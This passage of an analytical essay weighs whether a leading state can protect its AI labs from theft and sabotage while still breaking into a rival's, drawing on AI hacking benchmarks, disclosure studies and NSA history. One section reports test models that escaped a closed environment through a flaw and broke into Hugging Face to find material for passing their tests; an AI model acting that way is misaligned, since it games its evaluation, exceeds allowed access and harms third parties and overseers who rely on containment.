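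Observing a lab also overlaps with stealing from it. Someone who can report how a lab's research is going can usually report what the researchers have discovered, since either would fit in a short message. A state that tolerated observation for the sake of stability, as MAIM's proponents would like, would therefore have trouble protecting its algorithmic secrets. If it blocked both observation and theft, its rival would be uncertain about its progress, and Mazarr and his colleagues fear that such uncertainty on both sides would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

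### Riding out an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different standard for defence, under which an AI project should be able to survive an attack. Their strategy draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that attacks interrupted its progress less, and would prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster however the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

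Mazarr similarly recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, defending them actively and keeping spare capacity, along with a formal American promise not to attack China's AI work. The lesson he takes from the Cold War is that neither side had much reason to strike first because neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

Resilience makes the defence claim easier to meet, because a lab that loses a month to sabotage and then carries on still counts as defended. The simulation's results are encouraging here, since a growing industry replaces lost chips quickly. But resilience doesn't protect against theft, because nobody can take back copied weights, and each spare copy a lab keeps is another one to guard.

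If China adopted the same strategy, American sabotage would achieve less too. If both states were resilient, each could continue its own project but could not stop the other's, so the claim about attack would be false for both.

### One large site or many small ones

The protection that works best against theft is close to the opposite of the protection that works best against sabotage.

| The rival's aim | One concentrated site | Computing power spread over many sites |
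|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights | Harder: one exit to cap and few copies | Easier: more copies, and heavy traffic between sites |
| Steal ideas | Somewhat harder: fewer people and closer supervision | Easier: more staff and more conversations |
| Sabotage from inside | Harder to get in, but one success can stop everything | More ways in, but each success does less damage |
| Destroy the hardware | Easier: one target | Harder: dozens of targets |
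| Observe | Easy to find, hard to see into | Harder to find, but more people to listen to |

Traffic between sites makes theft much harder to prevent. If several sites train one model together and exchange an update as large as the full 10-terabyte file every hour, they send each other about 22 gigabits a second. A thief taking 15 megabits a second would add less than 0.1 per cent to that traffic. Encrypted private links would help, but the lab could no longer rely on a low cap on outgoing data, because its own work would need far more than any safe limit.

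A state could try to combine security with resilience by keeping the weights at one guarded site and spare chips at many others. The spare sites would hold no model until the main one failed. The state would need at least one backup copy of the weights, protected as strongly as the original, and the spare chips would sit idle or do less important work. China could build the same system.

The number of spare sites depends on how much computing power a state has. Suppose state A has eight times as much as state B, which is roughly what the simulation's 9 per cent share for China implies if the United States has most of the rest. A could lose half its capacity and still have four times as much as B. This advantage against sabotage comes from having more chips, not from guarding one site. Extra chips wouldn't stop B from stealing the weights of A's best model and running it on the chips B already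 had.

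## Can the leader in AI defend itself with better models and still break in elsewhere?

Having better models might stop a rival from stealing them, unlike having more chips. Leading AI systems now search software for flaws with little human help, so the state with the best systems can look for weak points in its own labs before anyone else finds them. It can then use the same systems against its rival's labs. Better models would therefore help with both attack and defence, which neither a bigger hacking force nor a sealed building does alone.

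The American government has already acted on a version of this idea. *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, by Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Department of Defense, describes the strategy the White House adopted in 2026 after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. American companies and agencies would use such models to fix as many security flaws as they could before adversaries had anything similar. Ferren calls this a "window of opportunity".

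### The patch-first window

Suppose A's newest model finds a batch of serious flaws in software that the labs of both states run. A repairs its own labs' software within a month. B's models can't find the flaws yet, so B's hackers can't exploit them even during that month. B's labs stay vulnerable until B's models catch up and its engineers repair the flaws. If B needs four months to catch up and one more for repairs, A can break in for five months while B can't. If B needs seven months to catch up, A has eight.

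In general, A can break into B's systems for a period equal to B's lag plus B's repair time. B can break into A's systems only if A's repairs take longer than B's lag, and only for the difference between the two.

| B's lag | A's repair time | B's repair time | A can get into B's lab for | B can get into A's lab for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 5 months | No time |
| 7 months | 1 month | 1 month | 8 months | No time |
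| 4 months | 6 months | 1 month | 5 months | 2 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months |

In the last row, A repairs slowly and B is only a month behind, perhaps because it has stolen A's model. The two states are then equally vulnerable to each other.

As long as A stays ahead, each of its new models finds flaws that B can't find yet, so B is always exposed through the flaws A's models have found in the last five to eight months. An intruder who gets in during that time may also leave a hidden way back in that still works after B fixes the flaw.

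When a flaw is in a commercial product, the maker normally sends the fix to every customer, including B's labs, so A can use the flaw to break in only until B installs the update. A does better with software that only B uses, but its models have to obtain that software before they can search it for flaws.

### Does the leader find every flaw first?

The calculation assumes that A's models find everything B's models will later find. If B's weaker models would find 40 flaws in A's lab over the next year, and A finds and fixes 95 per cent of them in time, two remain for B to find. The example of software with 100 flaws gave very different results depending on whether the two sides' searches overlapped, and the patch-first argument holds only if the overlap is almost complete.

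Test results give some reason to doubt that the strongest model will find every flaw a weaker one could. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested one of OpenAI's strongest models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top class, Elite. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent in each of the lower three classes. Astra did much better than Sol, but it failed many easy challenges while solving harder ones. If the strongest model doesn't find flaws in order of difficulty, a weaker model may well find one that it missed.

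A leader can partly address this by running its model repeatedly. On another of Irregular's test sets, Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. But the standard for protecting a lab is very high. Even Critical, OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking, only requires a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems, which is far short of finding every flaw in one. Searching for flaws in software also doesn't reveal which employee has taken a bribe.

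### AI 2027's forecast

AI 2027 gives the clearest numerical example of a leader that can both attack and defend. Dean measures each country's AI by its hacking horizon, the time an expert team of five would need for hacking tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. He forecasts the horizon of each country's best internal model, how much damage each side's sabotage does, and how secure each side's model weights are on RAND's scale.

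| Date | US horizon | Chinese horizon | US lead | China slowed by | US slowed by | Weight security, US / China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.7-fold | under 1% | under 1% | 2 / 0 |
| Dec 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4-fold | under 1% | under 1% | 2 / 1 |
| Dec 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5-fold | 2% | 1% | 3 / 3 |
| Apr 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4-fold | 3% | 2% | 3 / 4 |
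| Aug 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4-fold | 10% | 3% | 4 / 4 |
| Dec 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50-fold | 40% | 5% | 5 / 5 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 200,000 hours is a century of work for the expert team, and 4,000 hours is two years.

In this forecast, sabotage starts small in 2026, with some poisoned training data. Early in 2027 China steals the weights of the leading American model, despite America's roughly 2.5-fold lead in hacking. Both governments then attack much harder. At first they try to stay hidden, because one lasting bug can trouble the other side for weeks or months, but later they care less about being caught. Each side's AI agents also keep finding and repairing bugs at home. Dean credits China's air gap and the isolation of its staff with limiting its project's slowdown to 40 per cent.

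The slowdown refers to the pace of research, which Dean expresses as a multiple of what people would achieve without AI. In December 2027 the multiple is 1,000 for the United States and 200 for China. Without sabotage, it would have been about 1,053 for the United States and about 333 for China. American hackers therefore slow China's research by two-fifths but do not stop it.

By December 2027, both countries have level 5 security for their weights, so neither expects to steal the other's latest model. The United States can therefore defend itself and still break in elsewhere, if breaking in means partial sabotage.

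### Where the 50-fold lead comes from

Dean based the early horizons on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours to solve each one. Competition problems are easier than real hacking, partly because the organisers choose problems that someone can solve. Dean therefore counts a perfect score as a horizon of only five hours. His American model gets a perfect score in December 2026. After that, he extends the horizon by assuming that hacking ability will rise with his forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research. The 50-fold lead follows from that forecast, so it isn't independent evidence for it.

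The lead is also short in time. Between August and December 2027 the American horizon grows 500-fold, doubling about every two weeks. If it grows steadily, the United States passes China's December level of 4,000 hours in mid-October, so China is about two and a half months behind. In the patch-first calculation, a lag of two and a half months and a month of repairs would give the leader three and a half months of access. Faster progress increases the lead in ability but leaves the leader less time to repair its own labs before the rival catches up.

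### The poll on sabotage

Dean checked the effect of such a lead against a poll of ten participants in an online security session in January 2025. They were asked how long the hacking horizon of American AI would have to be, if China's were one day, for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. The group's answer was 23.2 days. Dean treats one month in three as a slowdown of about 33 per cent and interprets the answer as a lead of roughly 10- to 50-fold. In his forecast, the lead reaches 50-fold in the same month that the slowdown reaches 40 per cent.

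Ten people's guesses are weak evidence, and the question was about a rival with a one-day horizon. By December 2027, China has AI defenders behind an air gap that can do two years of an expert team's work. Nobody knows whether a 23-fold lead would matter as much in that situation.

One of the people behind the scenario later wrote in an online discussion that they had assumed, without much confidence, that the two sides' sabotage would roughly cancel out. If attack turned out to be easier than they had supposed, sabotage could slow both projects a great deal and change how the scenario unfolds. Dean's figures of 40 and 5 per cent are hard to reconcile with that assumption.

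Dean also tentatively expects both sides to approach a limit in 2028 that favours the defender. If he is right, the United States will keep its own labs safe but gradually lose the ability to break into China's, so it may be able to do both for only a matter of months.

### What the UK institute has measured

The best public measurements of AI hacking ability come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a time horizon similar to Dean's. AISI gives models small, self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and using a weakness in a website, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it was 16 minutes.

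AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The figures probably understate what models can do, since AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Estimates at the top of the scale are also weak, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Dean forecast a five-hour horizon for December 2026, but his figure isn't comparable with AISI's because he counts a five-person team's time at 50 per cent success.

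AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, called ranges. The newest range, Zero Energy, most resembles a lab because it imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has strong security controls and no deliberately built way in. Both Astra models took control of the research network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that the first attempt on it succeeded.

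Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons to be cautious about the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team, human or AI, was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that it does not show a model could evade a capable security team.

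The Zero Energy result helps the case for a leader with a modest lead. OpenAI was already using GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, and Astra was its next major model. The step from Sol to Astra raised the success rate on this target from zero to 100% of completed runs. A lead of a few months can therefore decide whether an attacker gets into a particular network at all. But AISI tested only the attack. Testing the patch-first argument would require letting Astra repair the network first and then seeing whether a weaker model could still get in.

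### How far behind is China?

Estimates of China's lag usually rely on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the leading ones are Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed American models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

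Later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the newer GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the same lag that October. The NCSC, drawing on AISI's work, said in December that open models lag by four to six months, and it expects open models with hacking skills like Astra's during 2027. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a shorter gap in general ability, 93 days for the best open model on 3 December.

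The doubling time converts a lag in months into a lead in ability. If the horizon doubles every T months, a state that is g months ahead has a horizon 2^(g/T) times as long as its rival's. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a gap of four to seven months is a 1.8- to 2.8-fold lead, and Barry's gap of six to seven months is a 2.4- to 2.8-fold lead. A 10-fold lead would require a gap of about 16 months, and a 50-fold lead more than 26.

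| Doubling time | Lead from a 4-month gap | Lead from a 7-month gap | Gap needed for a 10-fold lead | Gap needed for a 50-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, late 2025) | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 26.6 months | 45.2 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 15.6 months | 26.5 months |
| 3 months (invented, if the recent jumps continue) | 2.5-fold | 5-fold | 10 months | 16.9 months |

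This arithmetic is rough because it applies a growth rate from one set of tasks to a gap measured on others and compares the result with a poll about Dean's horizon. China may also have better models than its open ones, and the American labs have unreleased models. Even so, the current lead is several times too small by the standard of Dean's poll, and a doubling time of three months wouldn't make up the difference.

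The bar is lower under the contest model. If attack and defence are equally hard, a fourfold advantage in both is just enough for the leader to defend itself and still break in elsewhere. With horizons doubling every 4.7 months, that takes a lead of about nine and a half months, though nobody knows whether a horizon four times as long is worth four times the effort.

Some direct comparisons show a narrower gap. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. On the harder network, where the attacker had to get from one company into another, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. A DeepSeek attempt cost $2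 to $3 and an OpenAI attempt $17 to $46, so an attacker with the weaker model could afford many more tries.

### More copies as well as better ones

A state's lead in AI depends partly on how many copies of its models it can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If AI agents do most of the hacking and repairing, the amount of work a state can do depends more on computing power than on staff, and the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China.

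America's advantage in chips matters less when a state has only one target. Help Net Security reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A real lab would be far harder to attack, but even a thousand times that sum is tiny next to the $1 billion RAND allows for a top-priority operation. China has more than enough chips for one attack on one lab. The American surplus should help more with defence, where thousands of agents could search all the software a lab and its suppliers use for flaws, as long as someone then fixes them.

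### Evidence that AI helps defenders

In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source software. The seven teams' systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43, for about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

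The same year, researchers from Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, and several universities ran AI agents as attackers and defenders at once in 23 online hacking contests. The defending agents repaired a flaw in 54 per cent of cases, and the attacking agents gained access in 28 per cent. The defenders' advantage disappeared under stricter criteria, since only 24 per cent made a repair that also kept the service running and only 15 per cent prevented every intrusion. Models have improved greatly since then. The experiment also matched similar agents against each other, so it measured the balance between attack and defence, which gives neither of two equal states an advantage over the other.

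Anthropic's Project Glasswing is closer to the patch-first argument. From April 2026 it gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview before other firms and outside researchers could use anything similar. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares these companies with others that had no access. According to a social media summary of the results reproduced by Mediafax, 13 companies, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws, or roughly 36 more per company each month on a base of 29. The comparison group was 267 Chinese technology firms. The 13 companies' own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32.

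Those are large effects, but the most useful comparison is probably with 26 other large companies outside China, where the gain was only about 40 per cent. Anthropic chose the participants, so it is hard to separate the model's effect from the kind of company chosen. The study also counts disclosed flaws, which may not have been repaired yet.

### Repairs take longer than discoveries

In a controlled experiment, the research organisation Epoch AI tested how easily an attacker could turn a published fix into an attack. Bogaart and her colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. The model didn't need to find the flaws because the defenders had already found them. If the leader publishes fixes faster than its own labs install them, it can shorten the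 rival's lag to almost nothing.

That suggests the one-month repair time in the patch-first window gives attackers a lot of time, and that many organisations would take even longer. The NCSC now advises British organisations to fix flaws within hours and to take offline any old systems that nobody can repair. A leading AI lab should manage this better than a water company, but it would have to do so for every supplier's product it uses as well as its own code.

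Many break-ins don't depend on new flaws. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*, relaying TechCrunch, describes several intrusions since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous hacking tools. The tools got in through weak passwords and neglected systems, and quickly exploited weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites the NCSC's finding that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A lab that had repaired all its software first would still be vulnerable to an attacker with a stolen password.

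### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes what happened. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model in a closed environment. The models found a flaw in the environment, used it to get out, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass the tests. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

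OpenAI is as good an example as any of a leader with the strongest models in-house. Its engineers could have used those models to find and fix the flaw in the test environment, but they learned of the flaw because the models had exploited it. A lab whose model can find a flaw first may still not use it to search, or may search in the wrong place.

Hugging Face's defenders also had trouble getting help. They first tried leading American models, but analysing the attack meant submitting the attacker's commands and code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy". The American company then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could download and run itself, to investigate an attack by American models.

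AI companies have since strengthened their refusals. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This should hamper criminals, but it could also hamper a security team during an emergency. To address this, OpenAI runs a separate programme that gives selected customers stronger models for security work, and Mozilla and Cisco already use one of these models. Companies that join before an attack should fare better than Hugging Face did, while the others will have to prove that they are defenders when an intruder is already inside their network.

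### Should the leader withhold its models from the rival's defenders?

In the patch-first calculation, withholding A's best model from B extends A's access from one month to between five and eight. If B's defenders could use the model, they would find the flaws when A did, and A would keep its access only for the month B needs for repairs. Without it, B has to wait until its own models catch up. The same ban keeps B's hackers from using the model to look for flaws in A's labs.

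The United States withholds its strongest models. Project Glasswing excluded Chinese firms, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* notes that they had to rely on Chinese models. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, less than half of Mythos Preview's score. But withholding a model can delay a rival only until it builds its own version, and it doesn't weaken the models B already has for hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks.

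Restrictions can also weaken the defences of the country that imposes them. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it switched both off worldwide, and American defenders lost them too. Ferren says two discoveries reportedly led to the ban: unauthorised people had got access to restricted models, and users could sometimes get round the safeguards of public ones.

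Ferren thinks the ban risks wasting the window. He wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some attackers get them too, because he expects AI to favour defence once defenders use it widely. He still supports measures aimed at China specifically, such as tighter controls on advanced chips, which would put China further behind without taking models away from defenders at home.

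His argument is strongest for a whole economy, with thousands of companies that need help. An AI lab already has its own best model and can run it without safeguards, so a ban does little direct harm to the lab's own defenders. It may still hurt the lab through its suppliers, many of which are foreign, including the Taiwanese firms that make most AI chips. A rule based on nationality would also shut out the many technical staff at the labs who aren't American citizens. A state could therefore withhold its models and still defend its leading labs, while the rest of its economy became easier to attack.

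So far, access to their own models hasn't made the labs secure. OpenAI and Anthropic had the world's strongest hacking models for most of 2026 but were reportedly still at or just below SL3 in December, probably not because they lacked tools for finding flaws.

The arrangement also depends on keeping the model's weights from being stolen. A rival that stole them could run the model without any refusals, and its defenders and hackers would catch up as soon as it had copied the weights and set up the model. In Dean's forecast, China steals the weights in early 2027, and the American lead in hacking doesn't reach the 10-fold minimum from his poll until some time between August and December.

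## Can a state use weaknesses that it does not share?

A state that withholds its best hacking model from a rival can, for a few months, find flaws that the rival can't. American intelligence has long looked for a more lasting advantage in weaknesses that only one state can use. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, calls this idea "nobody but us", or NOBUS. With enough such weaknesses in the systems of rival AI labs, a state could break in without leaving its own labs open to the same method.

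### The problem the NSA wanted to solve

In the Second World War, German forces used the Enigma cipher machine and American forces used a different one, SIGABA, so the Allies could study a captured Enigma and read German messages without weakening SIGABA. *Nobody But Us*, Buchanan's 2017 essay for the Hoover Institution, starts from this contrast. Governments all over the world now run the same operating systems, and the same internet routers carry everyone's messages. A flaw in Windows that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry is also a flaw in the Pentagon's computers.

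The NSA tried to block the simpler methods of interception while keeping those so difficult that only the United States could use them. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said that if exploiting a flaw in widely used software takes "four acres" of supercomputers in the basement, the agency needn't feel obliged to get it fixed, because nobody else has that much computing power. Other advantages are geographical or legal. By a leaked NSA estimate, about 90 per cent of the world's internet traffic once crossed the United States. American companies that store foreigners' emails also have to answer American legal demands.

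Hayden's test works better against poor rivals than rich ones. Buchanan cites an estimate that a computer costing several hundred million dollars could, in about a year, break one widely used setting of Diffie-Hellman, a method two computers use to agree on a secret key. Breaking that setting would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks. Most governments could not afford the computer, but a top-priority Chinese operation could.

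China can't acquire America's geographic advantage, but that advantage mostly helps with observation. It is useful against a Chinese lab when the staff use an American service or their traffic leaves China, and it does little against a closed site. A rival can also take over access that a state has arranged for itself. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese campaign against American telecoms companies had reached the systems those companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

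### What happens to a flaw in shared software

The standard objection to keeping flaws secret is that a state and its rivals run the same software. Suppose state A finds a flaw and must decide whether to report it to the software's maker.

| Who runs the software | A reports the flaw | A keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Both can close it | It stays open in both |
| Only B | B can close it | It stays open in B alone |

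In the first row, a single flaw can give A a way into B's labs or a safer lab of its own, but not both. This row describes much of the software that AI labs run. Labs in both countries use the Linux operating system and PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building models.

A could try to escape the first row by fixing only its own copy. IBM and the NSA set a precedent in the 1970s, when they strengthened the American data encryption standard against a form of attack that academics published only around 1990, and kept the reason secret for more than 15 years. But that was one design, which few people had to understand. A quiet fix for an AI lab would have to reach its suppliers and many of its engineers, and a rival who noticed the change could work out what it was for.

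With a true "nobody but us" weakness, A would not face the choice. A could leave the weakness open on both sides because B could not use it.

### Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

A weakness is most clearly exclusive when exploiting it requires a secret key. Dual_EC, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption needs, uses published constants. Anyone who knows a secret number linking them can predict later output from a short sample, but to everyone else it looks random. Buchanan reports that the NSA became "sole editor" of the specification, so it was in a position to know the secret number. American officials certified the method as safe, and the NSA reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use it in some products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

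Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that such a secret number might exist. Nobody could work it out from the constants, so in that respect the weakness stayed exclusive.

Juniper Networks is an American company whose network equipment serves AT&T, Verizon, NATO and the US government. In 2008 someone changed its code, which made it vulnerable through Dual_EC. Observers widely assume that the NSA was responsible, according to Buchanan, though Juniper denied acting at the agency's direction. In 2012 an unknown intruder put its own constants in the code. The intruder didn't have to discover the old key because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green put it, it "merely had to re-key the existing back door's lock". Juniper didn't announce the problem until December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the company's investigators had linked the 2012 change to hackers working for the Chinese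 government.

For about three years, a weakness that was probably American exposed American customers to someone else. The intruder did not have to break the mathematics, because the supplier's own security failed. A state that plants a weakness in a product used by rival labs relies on the supplier to keep everyone else away from the code, and suppliers are often easier to break into than the labs they serve.

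### The Shadow Brokers

The NSA lost exclusive use of some of its hacking tools when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which some observers think was Russian, began publishing them online in August 2016, along with NSA documents. The most powerful, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows to spread from one computer to others on the same network. The NSA had reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft. One employee said that if it got into the wrong hands, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

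Someone, probably the NSA, warned Microsoft after the theft, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix, and parts of Britain's National Health Service had to shut down. In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr and Schneier (2017) wrote that WannaCry and a second attack, NotPetya, drew attention to a permanent drawback of such tools, since criminals can use the same unfixed flaws as spies.

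A rival may also learn an attack method by being attacked with it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an American attack. Another security company, Check Point, reported in 2021 that a second Chinese group had obtained and copied a different NSA tool by about 2014.

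These cases matter for AI labs because every use of an exclusive weakness gives the target a chance to record it. Some of a rival country's best defenders are likely to be watching its best lab. A weakness is therefore most likely to stop being exclusive when A uses it against the target A most wants to penetrate.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

A state can also lose its exclusive knowledge of a flaw without theft, if someone else finds the flaw independently. The rediscovery rate is how often this happens, and two teams published conflicting estimates of it in 2017.

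In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied a private research group's collection of 207 flaws and the tools that exploited them. CyberScoop gives their estimates for different periods. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in the public and internal records of four software projects.

| Source of the flaws | Number of flaws | Found by someone else |
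|---|---|---|
| RAND, private stock | 207 | 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year, 40% after 14 years |
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android phones | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | 3.5% |
| The four projects together | 2,679 | 12.7% |

Much of the gap comes from the two teams counting different kinds of flaws. The RAND team believed its sample resembled a sophisticated state's stock, so it probably contained flaws that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues counted every serious flaw that people reported, including easy ones, which more people find. In figures from the company Bugcrowd, the rate was 16.9 per cent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent for the next tier.

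The teams also differed in who counted as the second finder. RAND compared a private stock of flaws with those that became public. Herr and colleagues counted any two independent parties, including a company's own security team. They could count duplicates only until the maker issued a fix, because nobody reports a flaw that is already public. Even so, they recorded duplicate rates of 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android within three months, and they rejected RAND's figure of under 1 per cent for that period.

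RAND's sample is closer to what an intelligence agency would use against a lab, but the figure has a serious gap, because RAND had no way to know if a Chinese agency had found one of the 207 flaws and told nobody. The Shadow Brokers' release gives a very small check on this. Herr and colleagues note that somebody had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in it. They warn against reading much into that 20 per cent, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock leaked.

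These rates weaken the claim that A can defend its own labs more than the claim that it can attack its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that A keeps 50 secret flaws in software that both sides run. At 5.7 per cent a year, others find about three of them in the first year. A can still attack with the remaining 47, so its ability to attack barely falls. But A's own labs now have about three holes that A knew about and somebody else can use. If the finder reports them, the software makers will close them. If the finder is a rival intelligence service, A may not learn of the discovery until after a break-in.

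The longer a state keeps a flaw secret, the more likely someone else is to find it. At a constant 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of rediscovery reaches about 25 per cent after five years, which is how long the NSA reportedly kept EternalBlue. That is probably somewhat too high, since the same calculation gives 56 per cent after 14 years, whereas RAND found 40 per cent. The slides that both teams prepared for the 2017 Black Hat security conference list an average life of 6.9 years for the flaws in RAND's stock, so a state that found such flaws in 2017 could plan on using them for years.

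### AI and duplicate discoveries

Reports from 2026 suggest that AI has made duplicate discoveries much more common. In April Lang (2026) wrote to a security mailing list, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that his team at the software company Red Hat was getting reports of the same flaw from several independent groups that used AI. The duplicates arrived within the embargo, the period when the finder and maker keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, made the same complaint, and Tom's Hardware quotes him saying that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". New Linux documentation, quoted by Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers tend to find such flaws at the same time, "often on the same day".

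ROI AI (2026), however, said in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post in the same discussion, that it had reported about a dozen flaws to one major project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. A dozen reports from a company that sells AI analysis don't outweigh what the maintainers describe, though the maintainers haven't published a duplicate rate either.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws. It tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that AISLE's system had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four tries, and the ten together found 85. The test gave each model the files to examine, which removes much of the difficulty, so the results measure ability and are weak evidence of how often outsiders would find the same flaws. The results also depended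 heavily on the kind of software. When the models received an extra briefing on the code, they all missed the same 11 flaws, nine of them in code written in C, the language of much of the internet's older infrastructure. An agency would therefore be more likely to keep a flaw to itself in C code than in a web application.

The broadest data come from Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint from NIST and two universities. Published flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Among the flaws whose code the researchers could date, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. They couldn't say how much of the increase was due to AI, because few records name the tool behind a discovery and they could date the code for most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 per cent of the others.

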